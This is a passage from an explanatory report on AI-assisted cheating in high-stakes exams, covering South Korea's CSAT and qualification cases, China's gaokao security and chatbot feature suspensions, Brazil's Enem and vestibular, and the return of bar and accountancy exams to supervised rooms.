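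Electronic Times' *시험 중 전화걸자 '벨소리'* (2026) explains how the six cases were found. Supervisors collected the candidates' phones, then dialed numbers at random to check that the phones were off. One rang, and the agency voided its owner's exam. In the other five cases, "AI inspectors", staff assigned to look for high-tech cheating, caught candidates who had tablets or similar devices switched on.

The six cases are also mostly about possession. Calling a phone tests whether it is off, and a phone that rings could already have been handed in. Six violations among 11,554 candidates is a rate of about one in 1,900, more than twice the CSAT's rate for smart devices. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and the two exams used different checks.

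The government wants many more inspectors and has put 21.3 billion won into the 2027 budget for them and for high-performance radio detectors, according to 박 (2026) in *'AI 커닝' 방지에 213억…인력 전문성·미완성 탐지기는 과제*. According to the headline, the detectors are unfinished and staff expertise is also a problem.

### Longer bans and published scores

The government promised heavier penalties before the CSAT took place, and by early December several plans were moving at different speeds.

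| Exam | Existing ban | Planned ban | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAT | One year | Ten years for serious cheating | Approved by a parliamentary committee on December 2 |
| National technical qualifications | Three years | Ten years | Announced by the labor ministry on November 24 |
| Korean-language test for foreigners (TOPIK) | Two years | Ten years | Under consideration by the education ministry |

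The CSAT bill would punish cheating with a device more severely than possessing one, according to 조 (2026), *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과*. Anyone who used a device to photograph or send questions or answers, got help from AI, impersonated a candidate or obtained leaked questions would be barred from the exam for ten years. Candidates who merely had a forbidden communication device would still lose their result and be barred for one year. Those who committed minor offenses, such as ignoring a proctor's instructions, would lose only their result.

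If the law applied to the 111, most would probably face the one-year ban, because supervisors caught so few of them using anything. A single ten-year penalty for everyone would have punished a forgotten phone as severely as a hidden camera.

The bill would take effect from the exam on November 19, which candidates sat when the legal penalty was one year. It would also cover cheating in earlier years that the authorities discovered after that date. The education committee left it to the legislation and judiciary committee to check whether the bill can apply retroactively. The full assembly must then vote, according to 钛媒体's *10年不得参加高考，韩国着手立法严惩作弊者*. The bill also covers the entrance exams that universities set themselves and offers legal help to proctors whom candidates sue.

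For technical qualifications, the labor ministry also wants to raise the maximum prison sentence to five years, more than double the present limit. Longer sentences deter people only if they expect to be caught, and Han went undetected through three sittings before his marks exposed him. Better detection would probably deter more cheating than extending the ban by seven years, though the two can be combined.

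The ministry's plan to publish scores may be more useful. It will release the top two candidates' marks in each exam, and the average and distribution of scores in each subject. Other candidates noticed that Han's marks looked wrong, and regular publication would let candidates spot such marks in future exams. It will also expose some honest top scorers to public suspicion.

Schools and universities have also tightened their rules. On November 24, Choi Eun-ok announced that a pupil caught with a smart device in a school test would get zero in every exam that day, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea toughens school exam rules after smart-device cheating scandal* (2026). Universities holding their own essay exams brought in metal detectors, stickers for buttons and disposable aprons to cover clothing, according to Jung's *How AI cheating fears are reshaping college entrance exams* (2026).

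### The police cases

The government revoked Han's pass on November 16, and police questioned him the next day. On November 26 they applied for a warrant to detain him, partly because some of the devices he had handed in were damaged. Prosecutors took the request to court on November 30, on charges of obstructing official duties, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam* (2026).

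On December 3, the Seoul Central District Court rejected the request to arrest Han. It saw no reason to think that he would flee or destroy evidence, given his cooperation and the evidence that police already had, according to *Court rejects arrest request for man accused of AI-assisted cheating* (Yoon, 2026). The ruling decided only whether police could hold him in custody, and the criminal case continues. The exam agency has apologized for failing to prevent the cheating and is pursuing its own complaint against him, iNews24 reported. Other candidates plan to sue the agency for damages.

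A day earlier, another Seoul court had approved the detention of a man in his 20s. Police accuse him of trying to cheat with AI in Hanyang University's essay-based entrance exam on November 29, ten days after the CSAT. The court cited the seriousness of the crime and the risk that he would flee or destroy evidence, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul court issues arrest warrant for test-taker over AI-aided cheating* (2026). He has reportedly admitted misconduct in essay exams at Sungkyunkwan and Gachon universities.

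If those reports are right, the two men cheated or tried to cheat in six sittings between them, and only the Hanyang sitting led promptly to an arrest. Two people are far too few to estimate what share of cheating is detected, and Han sat his exams before the government tightened supervision. But the other five sittings are among the few known cases in which a cheat went unnoticed, and the evidence for each came from a confession.

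## How does China protect the gaokao, and can AI companies switch off the help?

China had years of practice in guarding the gaokao, while South Korea had four days to prepare for hidden AI. China searches candidates at the door much as South Korea does at the CSAT, but it could also count on domestic AI companies to stop solving photographed questions while candidates sit the papers. Other countries might want to copy this suspension of AI features, but neither the companies nor the Chinese government has published evidence that it reduces cheating.

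### Into the exam room

Gaokao candidates go through several checks before the exam. In 2025 the city of Yangjiang, in Guangdong province, sent candidates through an intelligent security gate and then past a metal detector, according to People's Government of Hunan Province's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Officials elsewhere also used biometric identity checks before, during and after the exam to catch impersonators. In 2026 Henan province introduced "silent entry", which requires candidates to pass both the gate and the metal detector without setting off an alarm, according to People's Government of Hunan Province's *Multiple Regions Update Gaokao Security Rules* (2026).

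Staff then check glasses by hand. *Eyeglasses at gaokao to be inspected* (Zhao, 2026) reports that candidates in Guangdong take off their glasses in front of a surveillance camera and put them on a desk for proctors to inspect. Fujian's exam officials teach proctors to look at the size and shape of the frames. Inner Mongolia told people who normally wear smart glasses to get an ordinary pair before the exam. It would not accept requests for exceptions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese College Entrance Exam Sites Now Inspect Eyeglasses*. An official in Guizhou said that the rule allowing only ordinary optical glasses came directly from the education ministry.

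During the exam, some regions use AI to monitor exam rooms. ETtoday's *中國高考多地啟用AI巡查系統* (2026) describes software that analyzes surveillance video for whispering, leafing through papers and other suspicious behavior. It saves the footage from just before and after each incident, and a human reviewer decides whether the candidate broke a rule. But a candidate reading answers off a lens may not whisper or leaf through papers.

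Chinese authorities can also jam radio signals, which South Korean law forbids. Police in Guangdong planned to look for unusual signals around the province's 608 exam sites. They also worked with education, industry, internet and market regulators to stop criminals from using large AI models to help candidates cheat, according to New Express's *全力防范“AI助考”违法犯罪* (2026).

Determined candidates can still get past the security screening. In 2022 one deliberately avoided it and took a phone into the exam room, then photographed the paper and posted the pictures in a group on QQ, a messaging service, to ask for answers. Police quickly identified the candidate, Zhao reports. The ministry cites the case as a warning, but fewer people would see the pictures if a candidate sent them to a chatbot instead of a chat group.

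### Carrying a device counts as cheating

Under Article 6 of China's Measures for Handling Violations in National Education Examinations, carrying any device that can send or receive information counts as cheating, so proctors do not have to show that the device gave anyone an answer. The education ministry reminded candidates in 2026 that this covers phones, smart watches and smart glasses even when switched off (Shan, 2026, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*).

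The table sets out the main penalties under the schedule of penalties for candidates, the Education Law and the Criminal Law.

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A candidate whispers to a neighbor or writes after the final bell | Loss of the score in that subject |
| A candidate carries a device that can send or receive information | Loss of the scores in all subjects |
| A candidate cheats in a serious way | A possible further ban of one to three years from national education exams |
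| Someone sits the exam for a candidate, or a candidate uses an impostor | Short detention or supervision in the community, with or without a fine, or a fine alone |
| Someone supplies cheating devices, or sells questions or answers | Up to three years in prison, or three to seven in serious cases |
| Someone organizes cheating in the gaokao | Three to seven years in prison and a fine |

Because the gaokao takes place once a year, losing every score sets a candidate back at least a year even without a ban. As in South Korea, the rule is easy to enforce but also covers forgotten phones. Deliberate cheating can be punished more harshly only through the extra ban for serious cases.

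### A criminal law for rings

China's legislature added Article 284-1 to the Criminal Law in August 2015, when cheating usually required a group. The article covers people who organize cheating, people who supply devices or other help, people who sell questions or answers, and people who take the exam for someone else, as well as the candidates who use them.

A joint interpretation of the article by China's highest court and top prosecution body took effect in September 2019. It covers the gaokao as well as exams for civil servants, lawyers, doctors and accountants. Organizing cheating in the gaokao is automatically "serious", so the three-to-seven-year sentencing range applies even to a small scheme. In a licensing exam, prosecutors need an aggravating fact to reach that range, such as 30 or more instances of cheating, 50 or more devices, or 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) in illegal income.

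The definition of cheating equipment includes software. A summary from the Pingdingshan city government lists programs as well as tools that can capture, record, transmit, receive or store exam questions and answers. Someone who sells an app built for secret help in exams could therefore face the same charge as a seller of hidden earpieces. An ordinary chatbot fits the definition poorly, because the interpretation is about equipment that can get around exam-room security.

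A candidate who, acting alone, photographs a question and sends it to an AI model fits none of the roles in Article 284-1, and faces the administrative penalties and perhaps other charges. Before the 2026 exam, police warned that selling or using wireless cheating equipment could lead to prosecution for offenses including illegal use of covert recording devices and disrupting radio communications, according to 新华网's *公安机关、教育部门提醒2026年高考考生诚信赴考* (2026). But according to the Pingdingshan summary, illegal use of covert recording devices carries a maximum of two years, and only when the consequences are serious.

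The law therefore punishes dealers in cheating equipment much more heavily than their customers. That made sense when one organizer served dozens of candidates and took most of the profit. Under the Education Law, police can still fine small suppliers one to five times their illegal earnings and, in serious cases, detain them for 5 to 15 days. But if a candidate buys legal AI glasses from an ordinary store, there may be no organizer or supplier to prosecute.

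### Who decided to suspend the AI features?

From June 7 to 10, 2025, the companies behind China's best-known chatbots restricted photo recognition during exam hours. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) names Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. The companies did much the same in 2026, and *大厂AI，激战高考* (Wang, 2026) describes the restrictions as already customary.

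No company has publicly cited a government order. On May 26, 2026, less than two weeks before the exam, Red Star News asked several companies about their plans. Baidu said it had received no directive, and iFlytek said it had no concrete instructions. Doubao's customer service was still waiting for official notices but already knew that photo-based problem-solving would stop, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Three days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that every major platform it contacted said its app would stay open, with special controls on exam-related features.

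State media describe AI companies' restrictions during the gaokao as voluntary. Xing's *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (2026), a commentary on a state news site, calls them technical self-discipline. Shandong Radio and Television's *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”* (2026) calls them an industry consensus, but links them to an earlier document in which five government bodies told schools and companies to guard against AI cheating. That document is probably the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the Chinese Ministry of Education issued in April with four other agencies.

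In April the education ministry, the internet regulator, the police and other agencies held a video conference on gaokao security and promised a crackdown on high-tech cheating, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). The education ministry's notice on 2026 admissions makes provincial committees responsible for exam security, but a provincial committee is badly placed to manage a chatbot that serves the whole country, so any coordination of the companies would have to come from national agencies.

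Officials most likely made their wishes clear, and the companies complied without a formal order. A chatbot that kept answering while its rivals refused could have gained users, yet the leading companies all restricted their services two years in a row. They may instead have simply repeated a gesture that had earned them good publicity in 2025. If they acted under pressure, a government elsewhere without that kind of influence should not expect the same cooperation without offering something in return.

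### What stopped working

The companies' restrictions differed. In 2025, Kimi refused all uploaded images during exam hours. City News Service reports that Doubao would still identify a landscape but rejected photographs of test papers. Alibaba disabled photo-based problem-solving in its Tongyi app and question answering in its Quark app, though both could still recognize ordinary images.

A selective filter causes less disruption for people who are not sitting the exam. They can still photograph a plant or a menu, and a blind user can still ask what is on a label. But the filter has to judge what an exam question looks like, so it can block harmless images or miss real exam questions. Refusing every image removes the need for that judgment but causes much more disruption.

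Reporters tested the 2026 restrictions outside a Shenzhen exam site at 8:30 a.m. on June 7, the first day of the gaokao, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (2026). They sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock gaokao paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the feature was closed to keep the gaokao fair and would return after each exam session. On a Huawei phone, it showed only a message that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam began, the reporters sent the same picture to Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, and none would solve it.

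The test was small, but the filter blocked practice material, so a student revising for another exam would have lost the feature too. Users did not always learn why the feature was unavailable, and someone who received the second message might reasonably have blamed the photograph or the phone.

Accounts differ on how far the 2026 restrictions went. CCTV's list of restricted features included photographing questions, image recognition, generating answers and explaining problems, and Xing adds essay writing. Wang reports that written conversation was unaffected. Each company probably chose its own restrictions, and none published a full description.

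Some of the AI help that stayed available was plainly harmless, and a complete shutdown would have blocked it too. Wang interviewed a student who left his 2025 physics exam close to despair and asked an AI model for advice before the next exam. The model's advice was to put physics behind him and concentrate on the subjects he had left.

### Where a suspension works, and where it doesn't

A suspension matters only if candidates get devices past the search at the door. Asia Business Daily reports that some Chinese internet users asked whether the suspension was necessary, given the exam's strict security. Others replied that traditional supervision could not keep up with small devices and fast models. Xie Yongjiang, an internet law scholar at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Beijing Youth Daily that AI could magnify even the smallest gap in how an exam is organized,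 Shan reports.

Xie's argument is reasonable because searches do miss devices, as the South Korean cases showed. If searches missed 20% of devices and the suspension made half of those useless for cheating, the share of devices that worked would fall from 20% to 10%. These figures are illustrative, because no one has measured either rate in the gaokao.

The timing of the suspension also helps deter cheating. The features stop only around the exam sessions, and Doubao said in advance that the exact changes would depend on notices in the app, so a candidate whose hidden equipment worked in May cannot be sure it will work on exam day. This should discourage people who rely on an ordinary app and have only one chance. It will do less to discourage someone with money and technical skill, who can plan for a publicly announced suspension.

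China has unusually good conditions for this policy. A handful of domestic companies run the popular chatbots, and the government already blocks many foreign ones. All candidates sit the exam within the same few days in June. Large technology companies also want to stay on good terms with Chinese regulators. Elsewhere, the main services may be foreign, and a company would have to honor requests from many governments at once.

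Switching off AI help would not work for most other exams because there are too many of them. South Korea alone has hundreds of national qualification exams, and the Chinese interpretation of Article 284-1 lists exams for lawyers, teachers, accountants, doctors, pharmacists and architects. If a chatbot stopped solving photographed problems during all of them, that feature would be unavailable for much of the year. A licensing body with a few thousand candidates has a weak case for interrupting a service that millions of people use.

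Even in China the suspension leaves gaps. A company can restrict its own service, but not copies of a model that people have already downloaded, such as Alibaba's small Qwen model, which can run on a phone. Chinese companies also can't restrict foreign services, even if China's internet controls make those harder to reach. The Shenzhen reporters tested chatbots on phones, not the assistants built into smart glasses, which are the devices that most worry exam officials. These gaps make it easier for a well-prepared cheat to avoid the suspension, while a schoolchild doing homework has no reason to try.

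That schoolchild is a much more typical user than a cheat. Gaokao candidates make up less than 1% of China's population, and almost all of them are honest. Companies that run homework apps for younger pupils also restricted question answering during the exam, Asia Business Daily reports. Each person loses only one feature for a few hours, which is probably why the policy has met so little resistance. The policy would be harder to defend if the restrictions lasted for weeks or if more people came to depend on these tools for work.

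### Refusing only the live questions

A more precise filter would refuse the actual exam questions and answer everything else. The exam authority could give the companies a confidential copy of each paper as candidates opened it, and the companies would compare uploaded pictures with that copy. A pupil with a mock paper or an engineer with a photographed diagram would still get help. No company has announced such a system for the gaokao.

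Comparing users' questions with the actual exam papers would be difficult. Provinces use different papers, so each AI company would need several, and the questions could leak from any company that had them. The system would also have to recognize questions from blurred or partial photographs. Because gaokao questions often resemble ones from textbooks and earlier exams, matching loosely enough to catch the real questions would also block innocent people.

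Privacy depends mainly on what happens after a match. A chatbot has to process a user's picture to answer it, so checking the picture against an exam paper and refusing to help reveals little more. Reporting the user to the police is a much larger step. If people uploaded 50 million pictures during exam hours and the filter wrongly matched one in every 10,000, refusing to answer would inconvenience 5,000 people for a few minutes. Reporting every match would leave investigators to sift through those 5,000 innocent people in search of what might be a few dozen cheats.

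The same filter could therefore be accurate enough to block answers but not to accuse people. An exam authority that wanted to use it for both would need a far lower error rate and someone to check each match before it acted against a candidate.

### Searching the records afterward

Companies can also leave their services running and look for cheating later. Global chatbot companies agreed to help South Korea do this after the 2026 CSAT. Other users don't lose any features, and the exam authority doesn't have to share the paper until the exam is over.

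Good records from AI companies could provide much better evidence of cheating than an unusual score. A picture of a question, sent from a candidate's account during the exam, is hard to explain innocently. It would be particularly strong evidence in China, because the photograph itself would show that someone had a forbidden device in the exam room. Investigators would not need to prove that the model's answer was right or that the candidate copied it. A company can also keep a record of a picture that its service refused to process.

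Investigators still can't identify a cheat from the records alone. A candidate may use somebody else's account, and a picture may have come from another person who leaked it. Images can also be fake. During the 2026 exam, police in Chaozhou punished a man who had used AI to create a picture of himself photographing an exam room with his phone, Xinhua reports. In Zhumadian, a man used AI to produce a false copy of the 2026 Chinese paper. Comparing a picture with the official questions should expose a crude fake, but investigators would still need to connect a real photograph to a particular seat.

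A search of companies' records would also have to be quick, because Chinese students choose their universities soon after receiving their scores. If it took months, an honest applicant would already have lost a place to someone who cheated. An authority would need to request the records immediately and leave companies enough time to find the relevant pictures. Companies that delete uploads quickly would have little to search.

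Searching uploaded pictures for exam questions reduces privacy for everyone who uses the service, because companies must keep users' pictures, including medical documents and family photographs, and link them to accounts. Officials may then want those pictures for purposes unrelated to exams. A narrower arrangement would have the exam authority supply the questions and the company search only pictures uploaded during exam hours. The company would then hand over the matches without giving general access to users' conversations. This arrangement would still need rules on how long the company keeps the data and how an accused candidate can challenge a match.

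This narrower search looks more practical than a national suspension for a country that cannot coordinate its AI companies. It requires cooperation after a specific exam, and it can support a penalty against the person responsible. But it works only with companies willing to cooperate, and a cheat may have gained a lot from a university place or a licensed profession before the evidence arrives.

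### No published measure of the effect

No reported figure shows how many exam questions Chinese chatbots refused in 2025 or 2026, or whether any refusal stopped a candidate from cheating. The ten cases that police publicized on June 8, 2026 were examples of online rumors, so they do not show whether AI-assisted cheating was common or rare.

After each exam, companies could count the refused pictures that matched the real paper and report the date and time of each, without identifying anyone. The count would exclude mock papers and ordinary homework. It would miss people who used other services, but it would set a minimum for how often someone tried to get help with a live question. If the number stayed close to zero for several years, the case for interrupting everyone else's homework would look rather weak.

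## How do Brazil's Enem and vestibular guard against hidden help?

Brazil publishes almost as little as China about how well its exam security works. Inep relies on sealed envelopes, metal detectors and proctors at the Enem, while each university that runs a vestibular writes its own rules. Between October and December 2026, police accused three people of using AI on a phone during exams for lawyers and police officers, and proctors found smart glasses at the University of São Paulo's entrance exam. No confirmed case of AI use has emerged from the Enem or a vestibular, but the published figures are too vague to rule it out.

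### One rulebook and many

Inep publishes a single set of rules for the Enem each May, so both good rules and gaps affect every candidate in the country.

Vestibular organizers can move faster, but each one protects only its own exam. On November 25, Fuvest announced that it would inspect candidates' glasses in the second phase of its exam, on December 6 and 7. Worry about AI glasses prompted the check, according to Correio Braziliense's *Fuvest vai fiscalizar óculos de candidatos na 2ª fase do vestibular 2027* (2026). Staff would keep any smart glasses they found until the exam ended, according to a Gazeta Digital article of the same title.

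The glasses inspection was manageable because Fuvest had called just over 31,000 people to the second phase, according to Veja's *Fuvest vai vistoriar óculos de participantes para evitar equipamentos inteligentes* (2026), less than 1% of the number who sat the Enem. But Fuvest announced it more than three weeks after the first phase, when anyone who had got through with hidden help had already taken an honest candidate's place.

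### What Enem candidates must do

Before entering the room, Enem candidates switch off their phones and any other electronics and put them in an envelope, which stays sealed under the desk until they leave. Outside the envelope, Inep bans watches of any kind, earphones, wearable tech, digital water bottles, and anything that can transmit or record data.

Candidates are eliminated if they break these rules or if their phone makes a sound inside the sealed envelope, though sounds from devices that people with diabetes need are exempt. Inep does not release an eliminated candidate's scores, even if the candidate sat both days. The elimination rules do not ban candidates from exams in later years, but they allow other legal penalties.

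Proctors can search anyone with a metal detector at any point, and a candidate who refuses without good reason is disqualified. From 1 p.m., half an hour before the exam starts, candidates may go to the restroom only with a proctor. This guards against the kind of restroom cheating South Korea found at the CSAT. An escort is less useful if a phone is already hidden there, so staff have to search the restrooms too.

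The envelope saves Inep from storing and returning more than three million phones. However, the phones stay in the exam room, and the envelope controls only the devices that candidates choose to put in it.

The ban on wearable technology covers smart glasses, but Inep's list of candidates' duties requires inspection only of special glasses brought because of a disability, not of ordinary-looking ones. Proctors could still examine a suspicious pair under their general search powers. The top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed on November 15, the second Sunday of the Enem, so Inep had no chance to learn from that case in time. It will have that chance before the replacement exam on December 15 and 16, which is open to candidates affected by power cuts that disrupted the first day in 39 places.

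### Counting the eliminated

Inep eliminated 4,359 candidates on the first Sunday of the 2026 Enem (Terra, *Primeiro dia do Enem 2026 tem 4,3 mil candidatos eliminados*, 2026) and, according to preliminary figures, 1,683 on the second (Diário do Nordeste, *Mais de 1,6 mil candidatos foram eliminados no 2º dia de Enem*, 2026). In 2025 it eliminated nearly 5,000 in total (Terra, *Enem 2026*, 2026).

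| Year | First day | Second day | Total | Eliminated per 100,000 registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,293 | 2,217 | 6,510 | 165 |
| 2025 | 3,240 | Under 1,800 | Nearly 5,000 | About 100 |
| 2026 | 4,359 | 1,683 | 6,042 | 120 |

First-day eliminations rose by about a third between 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean AI cheating increased. The rate was even higher in 2023, when AI models were much weaker and smart glasses much rarer. The totals also combine very different offenses, which in 2025 included carrying electronics, leaving too early, taking the question booklet out too soon and ignoring a proctor's instructions.

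The education ministry gave no reasons for the first-day eliminations in 2026. On the evening of the second day, Inep's president, Manuel Palácios, said the institute had so far received no reports of police incidents. That is weak evidence that AI cheating was rare, because a proctor who finds a phone can eliminate its owner without calling the police. Inep could reveal much more by publishing the number of eliminations under each rule, and a separate count for smart glasses would be especially useful.

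### The cases so far

The clearest accusations of AI use come from São Luís, in the northeastern state of Maranhão. In October, Federal Police said they had caught a man at the bar exam with a phone connected to an AI tool. He was released on bail, according to Imirante's *Homem é preso suspeito de usar inteligência artificial para fraudar Exame* (2026).

The other two cases arose in *concursos*, competitions that rank applicants for government jobs. On November 1, a proctor noticed a candidate for police chief using a phone, and police officers on site arrested him. They say he was using an AI tool to try to answer the questions, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Candidato é preso por usar IA em concurso em São Luís* (2026). On December 6, a proctor spotted a phone at the exam for police investigators, and police arrested a 25-year-old on suspicion of using AI, according to Jornal Pequeno's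 *Candidato é preso por uso de IA em concurso da Polícia Civil* (2026).

| Exam in 2026 | What officials reported | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, São Luís, October | A phone connected to an AI tool | Alleged by Federal Police |
| Police chief, São Luís, November 1 | A phone running an AI tool | Alleged by police |
| Police investigator, São Luís, December 6 | A phone in use | Alleged by police |
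| Fuvest, second phase, December 6 | Smart glasses, a smartwatch and a phone | Not reported |
| Enem, November 8 and 15 | 6,042 eliminations | Not reported |

In the police exams, the candidates used a phone that a proctor could see. A hidden camera and earpiece would have been much harder to notice, so these arrests are weak evidence of how often candidates use them. AI cheating in Brazil is also unlikely to happen mainly in one city. Proctors elsewhere may be missing it, or removing candidates without a police case.

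The arrests show why it helps to have police nearby. An officer who seizes a candidate's phone immediately may find the photographed question and the model's answer still on it, which is much better evidence than a proctor's memory of the screen.

Proctors found at least three candidates with electronic devices on the first day of Fuvest's second phase (aRede, *Candidatos são flagrados com eletrônicos na Fuvest 2027*, 2026). The devices turned up in São Paulo, Sorocaba and Campinas (Araújo, *Fiscais da Fuvest acham celular, relógio e óculos inteligentes*, 2026). Somebody had hidden a phone in a restroom (Barone, *Celular escondido no banheiro e óculos inteligente marcam 1º dia*, 2026). About 29,000 people sat the exam that day, so three cases are roughly one in 10,000. The new inspection may have deterred some people from bringing smart glasses, but the pair that proctors found could equally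 have belonged to someone who wears them every day.

### The older methods

Most documented fraud in Brazilian university admissions does not require AI. The Justice Ministry recorded two attempts to use electronic earpieces on the second day of the 2021 Enem, according to Tudo Em Dia's *Enem 2021*. In 2023, pictures of the first day's paper spread on social media while candidates were still taking the exam, and Inep called in the Federal Police. In February 2024, police in Pará searched the homes of a medical student suspected of sitting the Enem for two other people, and the homes of those two people, who had won places in medicine.

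Places in medicine are valuable enough that some people try to avoid the exam altogether. In August 2026 the Federal Police carried out searches in four towns in an investigation of fake diplomas sold to help people get into medical school (Jornal de Brasília, *PF investiga venda de diplomas falsos para facilitar acesso à Medicina*, 2026). The buyers probably wanted the diplomas because Brazilian universities can admit people who already have a degree without a new entrance exam. Searches in exam rooms would not detect this fraud.

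### Does the criminal law cover a chatbot?

Police in Maranhão booked both police candidates under Article 311-A of the Penal Code. Congress added the article in 2011, partly because the Supreme Federal Court had held in 2006 that passing answers electronically in a university entrance exam was not a crime under existing law.

Article 311-A makes it a crime to improperly use or disclose confidential content from a public-service competition, a public exam, a university admissions process or a selection process required by law. The offender must intend to benefit himself or someone else, or to damage the exam's credibility. The penalty is one to four years in prison and a fine. The prison term rises to two to six years if the act harms the public administration, and the penalty increases by a third if the offender is a public official.

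The law fits the old cheating rings well, because somebody had to get the questions out of the room. It also seems to cover a candidate who photographs a question and sends it to a chatbot, since the paper is still secret during the exam. It fits less well when a candidate asks a chatbot to explain a legal rule without copying anything from the paper, and courts will have to decide whether it applies. A defense lawyer could argue that this discloses no confidential content, while prosecutors could answer that the candidate *used* the content by looking up help with it.

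Even so, Brazilian law covers candidates who cheat alone more directly than Article 284-1 of China's Criminal Law, which targets organizers, suppliers and impostors. A first offender in Brazil is still unlikely to go to prison, because prosecutors can offer an agreement instead of a trial to someone who confesses to a nonviolent crime with a minimum sentence under four years. For someone hoping to become a police chief, losing that career to a criminal case is probably a bigger deterrent than prison.

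### Medical schools that test at home

During the pandemic, some private medical schools moved their vestibulares online, and some kept them online after classrooms reopened. It is unclear how many still offer online exams in late 2026. Candidates take the exam at home in a locked browser, which stops them from opening other programs on the same computer, and a webcam often records them.

A locked browser doesn't stop someone taking an exam at home from using a second device, such as a phone. Homes also lack the metal detectors and in-room proctors used at the Enem. Most of the evidence on webcam supervision comes from professional exams, several of which are now returning to supervised rooms.

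A candidate also needs less help to get into a private medical school. Many applicants can't pay the high fees, so the mark needed for a place is usually lower than at a free public university such as São Paulo, and a few extra correct answers might be enough. The school has a financial interest in filling its places and making the exam convenient, although it also has a reputation to protect.

A medical school that currently tests applicants at home could use Enem scores instead. Inep shares Enem results with private institutions as well as public ones, so the school could select students by a score from a supervised exam without running one itself. Applicants who missed the Enem would lose out, and the school would have to wait for the results, but these drawbacks seem reasonable given the value of a place in medicine.

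### Questions that people have already seen

Device searches cannot help if candidates know the questions in advance. Days before the second Sunday of the 2025 Enem, a medical student showed questions on YouTube that were almost identical to ones in the exam. The ministry annulled three questions and called in the Federal Police, according to O Popular's *Veja gabarito oficial do Enem 2025*. Itabira Online reported that the minister at the time said the other 87 questions remained valid, while a protest movement demanded that the government cancel the whole exam.

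The student had reportedly gathered the questions from people who had seen them in a pre-test, a trial that Inep runs to find out how hard a question is. Inep needs this because it scores the Enem with item response theory, a statistical method that takes account of each question's properties. In the version the Enem uses, the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly is

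P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and *c* is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. If *c* is 0.2, a candidate whose ability matches the difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly.

Inep estimates *a*, *b* and *c* by giving the question to students and studying their answers, and any of those students may remember it. Inep could estimate the values from the real exam instead, but it would then have to assemble the paper without knowing how hard it was. It would still need some questions with known properties to compare scores from different years.

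Three questions could decide whether a strong applicant gets a place to study medicine. Memorizing them beforehand also leaves no trace in the exam room.

Inep and the ministry denied that the exam had leaked, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Como funciona o esquema de segurança e revista no Enem 2026?* (2026). The denial could be true despite the annulled questions if the student only remembered the pre-test and never saw the finished paper, though this distinction makes little difference to honest candidates.

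Before the 2026 exam, the education minister, Leonardo Barchini, said Inep had completely changed how it runs pre-tests. He did not explain how, and said the method was secret even from him: "It's good for me not to know and for nobody to know."

Inep's other precautions protect the paper after the pre-test, so they don't help when a student remembers a question seen months earlier. Staff assemble the paper in a secure room where the computers have no internet connection and nobody may bring in a phone, a notebook or a bag. They encrypt the questions before transport. Barchini also said that Inep's systems had blocked thousands of hacking attempts (Girotto, 2026, *“São milhares de tentativas”, diz ministro sobre ataques hacker*).

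Secrecy makes the new pre-tests harder to exploit, but it also prevents outside experts from finding weaknesses in them. Inep could let a few independent specialists review the method in confidence. It could also search social media and tutoring sites for near-copies of its questions, early enough before each exam to replace the affected questions.

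## Why are bar and other professional exams returning to supervised rooms?

Three of the best-known professional exams have mostly gone back to supervised rooms. American bar examiners returned after the pandemic. The accountancy body ACCA ended most home exams in March 2026, and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students, followed in August. ACCA's chief executive blamed AI, but the other two returned mostly for different reasons. Remote proctoring caught few deliberate cheats even before a phone could answer exam questions, and cheats have more to gain now that capable AI models are available.

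### How remote proctoring works

NCBE, the bar examiners' national body, tried remote proctoring with 56 research participants on August 29, 2026. In *NCBE Completes Its First Remotely Proctored Pilot Test*, Dubbert (2026) reports that participants first installed a secure browser and an app that could turn their phones into a second camera. They cleared the area around them of books and unauthorized devices, and nobody else could enter. At check-in, the system verified each person's identity and checked the webcam, microphone, network connection and surroundings. Some services check the surroundings with a room scan, in which the candidate points the webcam around the room.

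During the exam, the software looked for events such as a person leaving the camera's view, someone else entering or a banned device appearing. When it detected one, it alerted a live proctor, who could intervene or mark the recording for later. Human proctors reviewed all the recordings after the exam and decided which incidents to take further, and the software made no findings of cheating.

Cheaper versions of online exams have no live proctor. When Texas held its bar exam online during the pandemic, officials could not see the candidates' video until afterward, according to ABA Journal's *California's recent bar exam disaster*. Watching several hours of video for each of hundreds of candidates takes a lot of staff time, so reviewers tend to rely on software to flag which parts to watch.

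### The device the camera doesn't see

As in Brazil's online medical entrance exams, a locked browser does not stop candidates from using a second device. The webcam, which is meant to catch this, mostly shows the candidate's face.

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, report that staff reviewing recordings could see nothing below a student's chest. The room scans helped little, because students moved the camera too fast or failed to show their desks. Reviewers found watching whole recordings so boring that they gave up and skipped to the moments the software had highlighted.

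A second camera should shrink the hidden area, but NCBE's pilot did not measure by how much. Exam hall staff can also treat any phone or radio signal as suspicious, which remote proctors cannot do however many cameras they use, because homes are full of legitimate ones.

Room scans also raise a legal problem. In August 2022, in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, a federal district court in Ohio held that a public university had carried out an unreasonable search by scanning a student's bedroom before a test. Baek cites the case as a warning for remote exams. The ruling rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government bodies, so it matters more to a state's bar examiners than to a private organization like ACCA. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

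### Tests with planted cheats

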